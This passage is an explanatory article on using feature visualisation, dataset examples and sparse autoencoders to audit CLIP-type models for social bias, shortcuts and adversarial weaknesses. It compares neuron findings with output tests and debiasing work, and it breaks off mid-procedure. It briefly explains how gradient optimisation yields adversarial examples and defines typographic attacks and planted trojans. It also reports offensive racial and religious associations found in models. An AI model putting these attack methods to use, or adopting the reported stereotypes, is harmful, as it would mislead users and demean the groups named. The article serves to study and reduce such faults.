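# Feature visualisation and dataset examples as tools for finding and correcting bias and adversarial weaknesses in multimodal models

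## Two ways of seeing what a neuron responds to, and the argument for using them in audits

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its task from examples. It consists of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on one number. Training sets the weights, and since there are usually millions of them, nobody can tell from the weights alone what a given neuron does. A unit is a part of the network whose response to an input can be measured as a single number, called its activation. A unit can be, for example, one neuron or one channel, which is a filter that the network applies at every position of an image.

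Feature visualisation and dataset examples are two techniques for finding out what a unit in a neural network responds to. Feature visualisation optimises an image to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Dataset examples are the real images in a collection that activate the unit most. Both belong to interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Since 2021 researchers have applied them to multimodal models, which process more than one kind of data, most often images and text. They hope that audits, in which a developer or an outsider examines a model for faults before or during use, can find biases and weaknesses that attackers could exploit inside the network before these do harm.

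Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea of looking for what makes a neuron fire to neuroscience in the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. Later experimenters found human neurons that respond to one famous person in many forms. The best known fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. In March 2021 OpenAI reported similar units in CLIP, a model it had announced two months earlier. One responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh with discovering this unit from dataset examples.

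### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

CLIP places images and captions in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The list of queries started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

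The model has two parts that learn together, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. Some versions of the image encoder are ResNets, which pass filters over the image. Others are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention heads to move information between positions in the input. The text encoder is also a transformer. A final linear step gives both embeddings the same number of entries, so one can compare a picture with a sentence by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

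Training proceeds in batches. From $N$ pairs one can form $N \times N$ combinations of an image with a text, of which $N$ are real and $N^2 - N$ are wrong, and training raises the similarity of the real pairs while lowering that of the wrong ones. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of text $j$, both scaled to length one, so that $u_i \cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity. The loss for the images is then

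$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among the $N$ captions. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect this probability. A second term uses the probability of the right image for each text, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

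This procedure uses no manual labels. If a word and a kind of picture often appear together on the web, training moves their embeddings closer together, whether the link is a fact, a brand name, writing in the photograph or a prejudice.

Other developers have since trained models in nearly the same way, and the term "CLIP-type model" covers them too. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, give the example of SigLIP, which replaces the choice among all captions with a yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair. A generative vision-language model instead takes images and text together and answers in text. Many such models connect an image encoder to an existing language model by a learned mapping, so faults in the encoder can carry over. Explaining one of their answers also means showing how the image and question combined, and Kibria, Lafond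 and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, found that the usual explanation methods often miss part of that interaction.

CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training for the particular task. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder embeds the sentences, the image encoder embeds the picture, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy. That matches the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

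The wording of the sentences matters. A class name by itself can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the bird). Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy from the sentence template alone and a further 3.5 from averaging over 80 different templates. An audit of CLIP's classifications therefore tests the model together with a particular list of labels, and a model that looks harmless with one list may behave badly with another that the auditor did not think to try.

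A linear probe is the common alternative to zero-shot use. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled pictures through it and fits a simple classifier to the activations near its output. The classifier gives each class one weight per unit and picks the class with the largest weighted sum. On ImageNet, such a probe raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on seven other collections of natural photographs and drawings fell slightly. Radford and colleagues asked whether the gain came from cues that hold only within ImageNet, and left the question open. If a researcher forces most of the weights to zero (a sparse probe), the remaining weights also show which units a class depends on. OpenAI used a sparse probe to see which concepts in CLIP combine into an ImageNet class.

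### Feature visualisation step by step

Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes the image $x$. Feature visualisation looks for the image

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. No formula gives the solution directly, so the researcher approaches it in small steps:

1. Start from an image of random noise, $x_0$.
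2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which tells for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the activation, and by how much.
4. Move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \,\partial a/\partial x_t - \epsilon_2\, \partial R/\partial x_t$, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are step sizes that the researcher picks by trial.
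5. Repeat until the activation passes a threshold or a fixed number of steps is over.

The gradients come from the same calculation that trains a network, but here they guide changes to the input while the weights stay fixed.

The result depends heavily on the penalty $R$. Nguyen and colleagues show that without it, optimising an image for the bell pepper output unit of CaffeNet, an older image classifier, produces coloured noise that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that no person would recognise as one. If the same procedure starts from a real photograph instead of noise, it easily yields an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to people but that the network labels as something else. In a well-known case, a network labelled a school bus an "ostrich". This method for explaining a network therefore differs from a method for attacking it only in the starting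 image and in $R$.

Researchers have tried many constraints on the optimised image. Some penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at each step. Others shift and rotate the image before each update, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A stronger constraint is to optimise the input of an image generator, which limits the search to images the generator can make. The results look far more natural, but Nguyen and colleagues note that with a powerful generator it becomes unclear whether something in the image comes from the network under study or from the generator.

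Optimisation runs from different random starts often end in similar images, so the images may show only one of several things a unit responds to. An image that maximises the unit for hartebeest is also likely to activate the unit for impala, another antelope, unless the researcher adds a term that rewards selectivity. Recognisable images remain hard to get from modern networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), which proposes a new method, describes the output of existing ones as often unrecognisable, with repetitive patterns and visual artefacts.

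### Dataset examples and the dataset behind them

To find dataset examples, the researcher passes every image in a chosen dataset through the network, sorts the images by the unit's activation and looks at the top few, commonly nine. There is no penalty to tune, and the images are real, so whatever they show about the unit holds for at least some natural inputs.

What the researcher can see depends on the dataset. If it contains no photographs of handwriting, a unit that responds to written words as strongly as to objects will appear to detect only objects. The model's training data is the obvious dataset to search, but an outside auditor may not have access to it and have to use another. Even a large dataset covers very little of the space of possible images.

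Nguyen and colleagues name further weaknesses of dataset examples. A photograph contains many things at once, so if a bird on a branch activates a unit strongly, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The top nine images can also come from only one of several groups that the unit responds to. For example, a face-detecting unit in CaffeNet responds to lions' faces as well as human ones. Synthetic images sometimes fill such gaps. In a scene-classification network, they showed that a unit that detects television screens also detects the people on them. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues, Nick Cammarata found neurons in CLIP whose responses change character between medium and strong activation. An auditor who looks only at the strongest examples will miss that change.

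### Units with several meanings, and sparse autoencoders

OpenAI examined a version of CLIP with a scaled-up ResNet as its image encoder and found most of its neurons "readily interpretable". It called them multi-faceted because they respond to photographs, drawings and words that share a theme. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so no single description fits its pictures. A model may also recognise something without having a single neuron for it. CLIP often recognises that a photograph comes from San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the OpenAI team looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. They supposed that the information lies in a direction (a pattern of activation across many neurons) or in something more complicated.

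The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has units, so several concepts have to share each unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network which researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations $h$ of one layer, a list of numbers, and its encoder turns them into a much longer list $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations as $\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises

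$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lvert f_k \rvert$$

The reconstruction term on the left keeps the rebuilt activations close to the real ones, and the sparsity term on the right pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each input is therefore represented as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called sparse features, and researchers can collect dataset examples for them as they do for neurons. The form above is the simplest; *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists many variants that enforce sparsity in other ways. In all of them, the features are an approximation fitted to the model, and the dictionary leaves out some of what the layer contains.

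### Social bias, shortcuts and adversarial weaknesses

An auditor might look for different kinds of fault. A social bias is a systematic association or difference in treatment tied to a group of people. A shortcut is a cue that the model relies on because it happens to go with the right answer in the training data. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) mentions a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them and will presumably go wrong on other snowy pictures. An adversarial weakness lets someone make the model err as they wish by changing an input. Two forms matter for multimodal models. In a typographic attack, the attacker adds written words to an image so that the model classifies the words instead of the object. A trojan is a fault that someone has planted in the model itself, so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output.

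A shortcut causes errors without anyone's intervention when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer, whereas an adversarial weakness does damage only when somebody exploits it. The same association can be both, since anyone who knows that a model relies on snow can add snow to a picture. Social bias need not reduce accuracy, because a biased answer counts as correct if the test pictures contain the same skewed association as the training pictures. Tests can miss shortcuts for the same reason. Radford and colleagues caution that even a zero-shot model can exploit accidental correlations that its training data share with the test.

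Detecting a fault means showing that the model has it, while correcting it means changing the model, or the system around it, so that the fault no longer appears in its behaviour, without ruining what the model did well. Developers can retrain on different data, adjust the embeddings or outputs, or ablate a component (switch it off and see what changes in the output). Only some of these remedies require any knowledge of the model's units.

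### The argument in four steps

The case for looking inside multimodal models with these tools rests on a chain of claims:

1. Units, or sparse features, carry concepts that a person can recognise.
2. The pictures show what a unit does on the inputs that the model meets in use.
3. An unwelcome concept in a unit predicts unwelcome behaviour of the model.
4. Knowing the unit makes it possible to repair the model.

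The claim about detection goes back to the post in which OpenAI announced CLIP's multimodal neurons. After describing some units with prejudiced associations, OpenAI hopes that such tools will help practitioners to "preempt potential problems" by discovering the associations ahead of time. It rightly notes that people find it hard to anticipate many biased behaviours, and hence to measure them. OpenAI is much less hopeful about repair. It expects the biases to remain in the system whether developers fine-tune the model (train it further for a task) or use it zero-shot. The claim that knowing about a unit makes repair possible therefore needs support from elsewhere.

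Calls to use feature visualisation in audits date back to at least 2019, but they were milder than later citations suggest. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues write that others have proposed feature visualisations as auditing tools, citing a 2019 survey and the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The survey does suggest that it might be fruitful to build the technique into testbeds for AI applications, but only as half of one item in a closing list of future directions. The report recommends that developers and funders support research into interpretability in general, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing. It mentions feature visualisation only in an appendix, as one example of how researchers characterise the internal parts of a model. It also warns that interpretability without sufficient rigour could produce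 "unjustified trust" through misleading explanations. Nearly four years after OpenAI's post, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed as an open question whether researchers can develop tools to detect bias at the level of mechanisms.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. OpenAI found many interpretable neurons, which supports the claim that units carry recognisable concepts, at least for one version of CLIP. But it found no San Francisco neuron, although the model plainly represents the city, so an audit that checks units one by one can miss things the model represents. Whether the pictures show what a unit does is a separate question. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process synthetic visualisations largely along different paths from natural images, and proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small class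 of networks.

The step from a unit to the model's behaviour is perhaps the easiest to take for granted. A unit may respond strongly to something and still have little influence on the answer, because later layers give it little weight or other units outweigh it. Checking this requires ablating the unit or testing the model's behaviour directly. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes two direct tests of behaviour. In one, researchers optimised images so that a captioning model would produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches and trees with no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the model had captioned correctly, and the new caption still mentioned a bird. In the other, synthetic videos for a model that recognises activities looked like unrelated frames in no order, and shuffling the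 frames of real videos left the model's top answers much the same.

In both cases researchers suspected a problem from the pictures and confirmed it with an ordinary test of the outputs. The pictures gave them the idea for the test, but a tester who had thought of erasing birds from photographs could have found the captioner's shortcut without them. Both visualisations started from the model's final output, so nobody had to infer the behaviour from a hidden unit. The survey reports no repair in either case.

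Anyone who can run a model can test its outputs, but visualisation needs access to its weights, so it is worthwhile where it finds a fault that output tests would probably have missed. In one possible example, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on images with swapped colour channels, as might happen through a programming error. Accuracy scores might well not reveal the error, but the visualisations came out in the wrong colours. However, the researchers had introduced the error themselves and knew what the pictures should have looked like.

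## Prejudiced associations found in CLIP's neurons

Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder and found neurons for seasons, brands and comic-book heroes, as well as a few that combine a group of people with something threatening or degrading. Bias was only one of their topics, but they describe their methods in enough detail for a reader to judge the study as a bias audit. Their findings can also be compared with those of other researchers, some of them also at OpenAI, who tested CLIP for prejudice using only its outputs.

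### How the researchers worked out what a neuron does

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP and focused on a mid-sized one, RN50x4. They had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest versions and could not say why. An auditor usually cannot choose the model's size, so this could be a serious obstacle.

In RN50x4 the layer has about 2,560 neurons. The researchers looked at feature visualisations, dataset examples, and the English words that activate a neuron most when given to the image encoder as pictures. The word test works only because CLIP can read text in images. Unlike a photograph, a picture of the word "Allah" contains nothing else that could explain the response.

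The researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons to estimate how many a person can interpret. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, nine (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and three (6%) as yet uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. If the sample is typical, the layer has about 150 neurons that nobody could describe, and an auditor would learn nothing about those by inspecting them. The researchers also judged their own descriptions, and they do not report whether other people would have described the neurons in the same way from the same pictures.

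For a few neurons, "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also plots how the mix of image categories changes with activation. The researchers divided each neuron's activation range into equal intervals and drew the same number of images for each interval from a validation set that resembles CLIP's training data. They had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron, and the plot shows each category's share of each interval. Nick Cammarata, who made the plots, labelled more than 1,500 images for them.

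The blind labelling is a safeguard, because someone who knows that a picture strongly activated an "Africa neuron" will be inclined to see something African in it. But the labeller still picked the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, so some discretion remains.

### Steering a visualisation towards faces

A neuron that responds to a region of the world may respond to its flags, place names, buildings and people. Ordinary feature visualisation tends to show only one of these or blend them into an incoherent image, so Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the optimised image towards a theme.

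The researcher first collects images of the theme, for example faces, and trains a linear probe on a lower layer of the network to tell them from ordinary images. This gives a list of weights $w$, one for each entry of the lower layer's activations. Let $g(x)$ be those activations for the image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation, from the lower layer up to the chosen neuron. Ordinary feature visualisation maximises $f(g(x))$. The faceted version maximises

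$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the effect of a small change in each lower-layer entry on the neuron. Multiplied by the entry itself, it roughly measures how much that entry contributes to the neuron's activation. The second term is therefore large when the neuron gets its activation through entries that are typical of the theme.

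A simpler objective would add $w^{T}g(x)$, which rewards any face-like content whether or not the neuron uses it. Goh and colleagues tried this and got much worse pictures. They think the gradient acts as a filter that reduces the influence of whatever does not matter to the neuron.

The face theme used FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race and gender, and a second face dataset. An auditor can use the resulting pictures to see what sort of face a neuron responds to most strongly. But the objective favours faces, so a face in the result is weak evidence that faces matter much to the neuron in ordinary use.

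### The associations

Many neurons in this layer respond to sensitive subjects. Goh and colleagues list neurons for age, gender, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parenthood, while ethnicity is mostly represented by neurons for regions. They do not treat such a neuron as proof of prejudice. One neuron responds to hate speech and sexual content, but they note that it might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. The more worrying neurons respond both to a group of people and to something bad.

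One such neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that the association was not limited to a single neuron, the researchers compared words across the whole layer. They took the activations for a picture of each word and subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words. Without this subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, but only because all the pictures show black letters on a white background. With it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" have a similarity of 0.52, the highest the researchers observed for any word that does not contain "terror". This makes the association between the words hard to dismiss, but it does not show how CLIP treats a photograph of a Muslim person, because the comparison used only pictures of words.

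Another neuron, for illegal immigration, responds to the countries of Latin America. In its post about the work, OpenAI numbers this neuron 395 and also describes neuron 1257, which fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compares neuron 1257 to earlier incidents in which photo-tagging systems made the same error.

The neuron for Donald Trump shows how easily one can read too much into such findings. Pictures about black and gay rights gave it strongly negative activations. The first sample held only four such pictures, so the researchers found 20 more by image search, and these mostly gave activations three to six standard deviations below zero. These values are weaker evidence of political prejudice than they seem, because the researchers measured them before the ReLU step. Later parts of the network would receive the same zero for a rainbow flag as for anything else that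 fails to activate the neuron.

The emotion words come closer to showing that CLIP uses such associations. Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives to an image and a sentence as

$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the neurons in the layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of the sentence and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given sentence, $W x_{\text{text}}$ is then a list of weights, one per neuron. The researchers computed such lists for sentences like "i am feeling jealous" and used a sparse classifier to pick out the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness. "Accepted" drew on a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" on one for overweight people, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture.

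For each emotion they showed, they checked the approximation by artificially raising the top neuron's activation while CLIP processed a blank image. The score for the emotion word rose. This causal test covers only the top neuron for each emotion, which need not be the neuron for a protected trait. Nobody tested whether CLIP would choose "pressured" more often for photographs of Asian people.

### The Africa neuron and the limits of the strongest examples

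RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for one of them. Its strongest activations come from national markers such as flags, country names, maps, television networks and web domains. Most of the images that activate it at medium strength are about ethnicity. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, whereas a flag gives strong evidence but seldom appears.

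An auditor who looked only at the top nine dataset examples would probably label the neuron "African countries". But medium activations are much more common than strong ones, because the number of images falls off roughly exponentially as the activation rises. So on most of the images that activate the neuron appreciably, it responds to what people look like. The label would be misleading in an application that processes photographs of people and hardly any flags.

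The article's account of this neuron is a little inconsistent. The text calls it the East Africa neuron, but the plot's caption gives "Ghana", a country in West Africa, as the word that activates it most. The caption also lists people of African descent among the strongest activations. People have to name neurons from mixed evidence, so even a careful article may give conflicting descriptions of the same neuron.

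The plots have a further limit, which the researchers explain themselves. They show precision, meaning the share of the images at a given activation that belong to a category. They do not show recall, the share of the images in a category that activate the neuron. Let $A$ stand for "the activation is above some threshold" and $C$ for "the image belongs to the category". The two are related by Bayes' rule:

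$$P(A \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(C)}$$

More than 90% of the images that activate the Trump neuron by over 30 standard deviations are related to Trump, so $P(C \mid A)$ is above 0.9. As a made-up example, suppose that one image in a million activates it this strongly and one in 10,000 is related to Trump. Then only about 0.9% of the Trump images activate it this strongly. The rest have activations near zero, where they are hard to pick out from the far more numerous unrelated images.

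Recall is often the relevant measure for questions about bias. The harm may be small if only a few pictures of Muslims activate the terrorism neuron, but it is large if most do. To estimate recall, an auditor has to collect pictures of the category independently and measure the activations. Goh and colleagues did this for the Trump neuron with photographs of 11 public figures from an image search, and warn that such a sample may not be representative.

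A stereotype could be spread over many neurons, as San Francisco seems to be, so failing to find a neuron for a prejudice against some group is only weak evidence that CLIP lacks that prejudice. Finding none in one version of CLIP is also little evidence about another version. Every version examined has an Australia neuron, but some lack one for the United Kingdom, and Trump is the only person for whom a neuron was found in all of them. Comparing word pictures across the whole layer does not depend on a single neuron and could reveal a scattered stereotype, but only if somebody thinks of the words to compare.

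### What tests of the outputs found

Another group at OpenAI looked for the association between black people and apes from the outside. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, had a version of CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace photographs zero-shot. Besides 14 labels that combine race and gender, they offered it "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model put 4.9% of all the faces into one of the non-human classes, but the rate varied greatly between groups:

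| FairFace group | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Radford and colleagues report the same percentages in the paper that introduced CLIP. They also found that the model distinguished men from women with over 95% accuracy for every race, so an ordinary accuracy test on that task would have raised little concern.

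The table shows that a CLIP model's behaviour reflects the same prejudice as neuron 1257, and the test needed no access to the model's internals. It does not show that the neuron causes the behaviour, because the test and the neuron involve different models with no neurons in common. Agarwal and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, while neuron 1257 belongs to RN50x4, a ResNet.

The crime column shows how much an output test depends on its labels. The list did not include "terrorist", and the model gave crime-related labels to white faces more often than to Middle Eastern ones, so an auditor with only these results would have had no reason to suspect a link between the Middle East and terrorism. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people under 20 got the crime-related and animal labels most often, and they repeated the test with "child" added to the list. Among those aged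 10 to 19, the share with such a label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Nobody could have predicted this effect from a picture of a neuron, because it depends on the user's list of labels.

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the handful of labels with a long list. Their taxonomy, So-B-IT, has 374 words, in ten categories according to the abstract, although the full list in the appendix has nine. They took words from earlier studies of bias and used a language model to suggest more, of which they kept about 40%. Each word went into a caption such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person", and the model ranked the FairFace photographs by their similarity to it. Since FairFace is balanced, the 100 most similar faces should come from all groups about equally if the model has no bias on that word. They also computed for each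 caption $c$ and group $G$ the score

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{g \in G} d(c,g) - \operatorname{mean}_{g' \notin G} d(c,g')}{\operatorname{std}_{u \in D}\, d(c,u)}$$

where $d$ is the cosine similarity between caption and image and $D$ is the whole set of photographs. It measures how much closer the caption is to the group than to everybody else, in standard deviations.

In OpenCLIP, a model trained like CLIP on a public dataset, "terrorist" scored above 1 for Middle Eastern faces, among the largest associations in the study. The ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP also linked the word with Middle Eastern men more than with other groups. These results, which come from photographs of people, support an association similar to the one seen in the neuron three years earlier.

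*Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) found a similar result for religion and nationality, using about 3,500 photographs from Flickr. It lists the 15 pleasant or unpleasant words that CLIP matched most closely with each group. For Islam, 11 of the 15 are unpleasant, including "terrorist" and "extremist", compared with two for Christianity. "Undocumented" and "illegal" are among the closest words for Mexican images, which is consistent with the immigration neuron. But "undocumented" is also near the top for American images, so that word alone may be weaker evidence of a specific association with Mexicans than it seems.

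### Findings that only one of the approaches produced

The output tests also found associations that Goh and colleagues do not mention. In Janghorbani and de Melo's lists, 12 of the 15 words for Jewish images are unpleasant, and they too include "extremist" and "terrorist". Hamidieh and colleagues found that more than half of the 100 faces that OpenCLIP retrieved for "homemaker" were of Indian women. RN50x4 may have no neurons that reflect these associations, or nobody may have looked for them. Output tests also measure how large a bias is, which makes it possible to compare models and check whether a remedy works. Hamidieh and colleagues used such measurements to show that a version of CLIP whose developers had reduced its gender bias had more racial bias than the other three models they tested.

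Examining the neurons revealed possible associations that the word lists would have missed. So-B-IT does not include "accepted", "pressured" or any animals. It does include "confident", but FairFace has labels only for race, gender and age, so a link between confidence and body weight could not have shown up. Goh and colleagues illustrate the general point with a hypothetical bias against parents when a child's drawing hangs in the background. An auditor would be unlikely to think of testing for that, but might do so after finding a neuron that responds to children's drawings and to the word "mom".

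*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages and found that bias depends on factors including a language's grammatical gender and how much training data exists for it. The English-only audits above could not show this.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked instead at training data, using a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs on which others have trained CLIP models. The team used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million detected people by perceived gender and race, and found that men and people who look Black or Middle Eastern appear more often than expected with crime-related content. How often each gender appears with a term in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This partly explains where a prejudice comes from, which neither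 neurons nor outputs can do alone. However, this approach needs the training data, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's.

An auditor can miss a bias even with access to the training data. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) audited SteerViT, a non-CLIP system that highlights the part of an image that a phrase describes. They showed it pictures of four people who differed only in a trait such as race and asked for something that was not in the picture. SteerViT highlighted the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often when asked for "the monkey" than for "the dog", and 9.2 points more often for crime words than for names of occupations. The words "criminal" and "thief" do not occur in the captions on which its developers trained the steering part, so searching those captions for them would have found nothing.

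In the same study, Azizi and colleagues then switched off the six layers that bring text into the image encoder, one at a time. Switching off the fifth reduced the difference between crime words and occupations from 9.2 points to 0.5. They started from a measured behaviour and looked for its cause with ablation, without visualising any units, whereas Goh and colleagues started from neurons and worked towards behaviour. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) likewise starts from the complaint that standard audits measure a model's bias without locating it.

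### Claims about behaviour that the 2021 study did not test

Goh and colleagues write that neurons for protected traits may reflect prejudice, or that later parts of the model may use them to produce biased behaviour. The article doesn't test this for CLIP's associations with groups of people, including those in the terrorism, immigration and Africa neurons. It does test attacks that use written words to fool CLIP, counting successes over 1,000 images for each attack.

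OpenAI expects the biases to survive fine-tuning and to have both visible and nearly invisible effects in deployment, but its post cites no measurements for either claim. Later tests of model outputs make the visible effects credible, at least for other versions of CLIP in zero-shot use, but do not establish whether the neurons the researchers found are responsible.

The missing experiment on neuron 1257 is fairly simple because OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 with the post. One could have that model classify the FairFace photographs using Agarwal and colleagues' labels, then set the neuron to zero and repeat the test. If far fewer Black faces then got an animal label, the neuron would be a cause of the errors as well as a sign of them. If the number hardly changed, the association would have to lie mostly in other neurons, as one would expect if CLIP stores it the way it seems to store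 San Francisco.

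## Attempts to remove social bias from inside vision-language models

In 2021, OpenAI described neurons in CLIP that encoded prejudiced associations, but did not report switching any of them off. Since then, several groups have edited internal parts of vision-language models and measured whether this reduced a social bias. They mostly chose the parts by computing a score from labelled images, and in one case a person read written descriptions of the parts, but none of the groups started from a feature visualisation.

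Other researchers have reduced bias without knowing where it sits in the model. Their results set the standard for the internal repairs.

### A repair that ignores the model's internals

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains only a prefix of two artificial word embeddings, which goes in front of text queries such as "A photo of a smart person". During training, a small classifier predicts a person's gender from the similarity scores between their face and a set of these queries, and the prefix is trained to make the classifier fail.

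The easiest way to defeat the classifier is to give every face the same score, which would make the model useless. Berg and colleagues therefore added CLIP's own training loss on ordinary image-caption pairs. Without it, the gender skew fell by 69%, but CLIP became 25% worse at retrieving the right photograph for a caption.

They measured the skew with MaxSkew. Take the $k$ faces that the model ranks highest for a query, and let $r_g$ be the share of group $g$ among them. If $G$ is the set of groups, then

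$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{g \in G}\, \ln \frac{r_g}{1/|G|}$$

MaxSkew@1000 is zero when all groups appear equally often. With two genders, its maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, reached when every retrieved face has the same gender. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the FairFace photographs, the prefix lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.113. For a single query, that would mean the share of the more frequent gender fell from about 63% to 56%. Caption retrieval improved by 3%, and accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

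The prefix transfers less well than these figures suggest. Berg and colleagues trained it on ten adjectives, including "good", "evil", "smart" and "criminal". On a second face collection, UTKFace, it reduced MaxSkew by 37% but increased another measure, which covers the whole ranking, by 17%. The prefix also leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so it doesn't help a developer who trains a classifier on them.

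### Tracing gender bias with causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular part of a system. Weng, Gao and colleagues applied it to GLIP in *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024). GLIP is a 2022 object detector that takes a picture and a list of object names and marks where the objects are. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers an older detector and a single task, but it explains the method clearly.

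Its bias score uses false positives, cases in which GLIP reports an object that is not in the picture. Let $\text{FPR}(o, g)$ be the false positive rate for object $o$ in pictures of people of gender $g$. The score is

$$\text{BIAS}_{VL} = \sum_{o} \bigl|\text{FPR}(o, \text{male}) - \text{FPR}(o, \text{female})\bigr|$$

GLIP tended to see pets and furniture that were not there in pictures of women, and vehicles in pictures of men.

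Let $x$ be the original input, $z(x)$ the values that a chosen component takes on it, and $B$ the resulting bias score. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input and record $B(x, z(x))$.
2. Make a version $x'$ of the input without the gender information. Weng and colleagues masked the pixels of the person in the image, or replaced "man" and "woman" in the text with "person". Record the component's new values $z(x')$.
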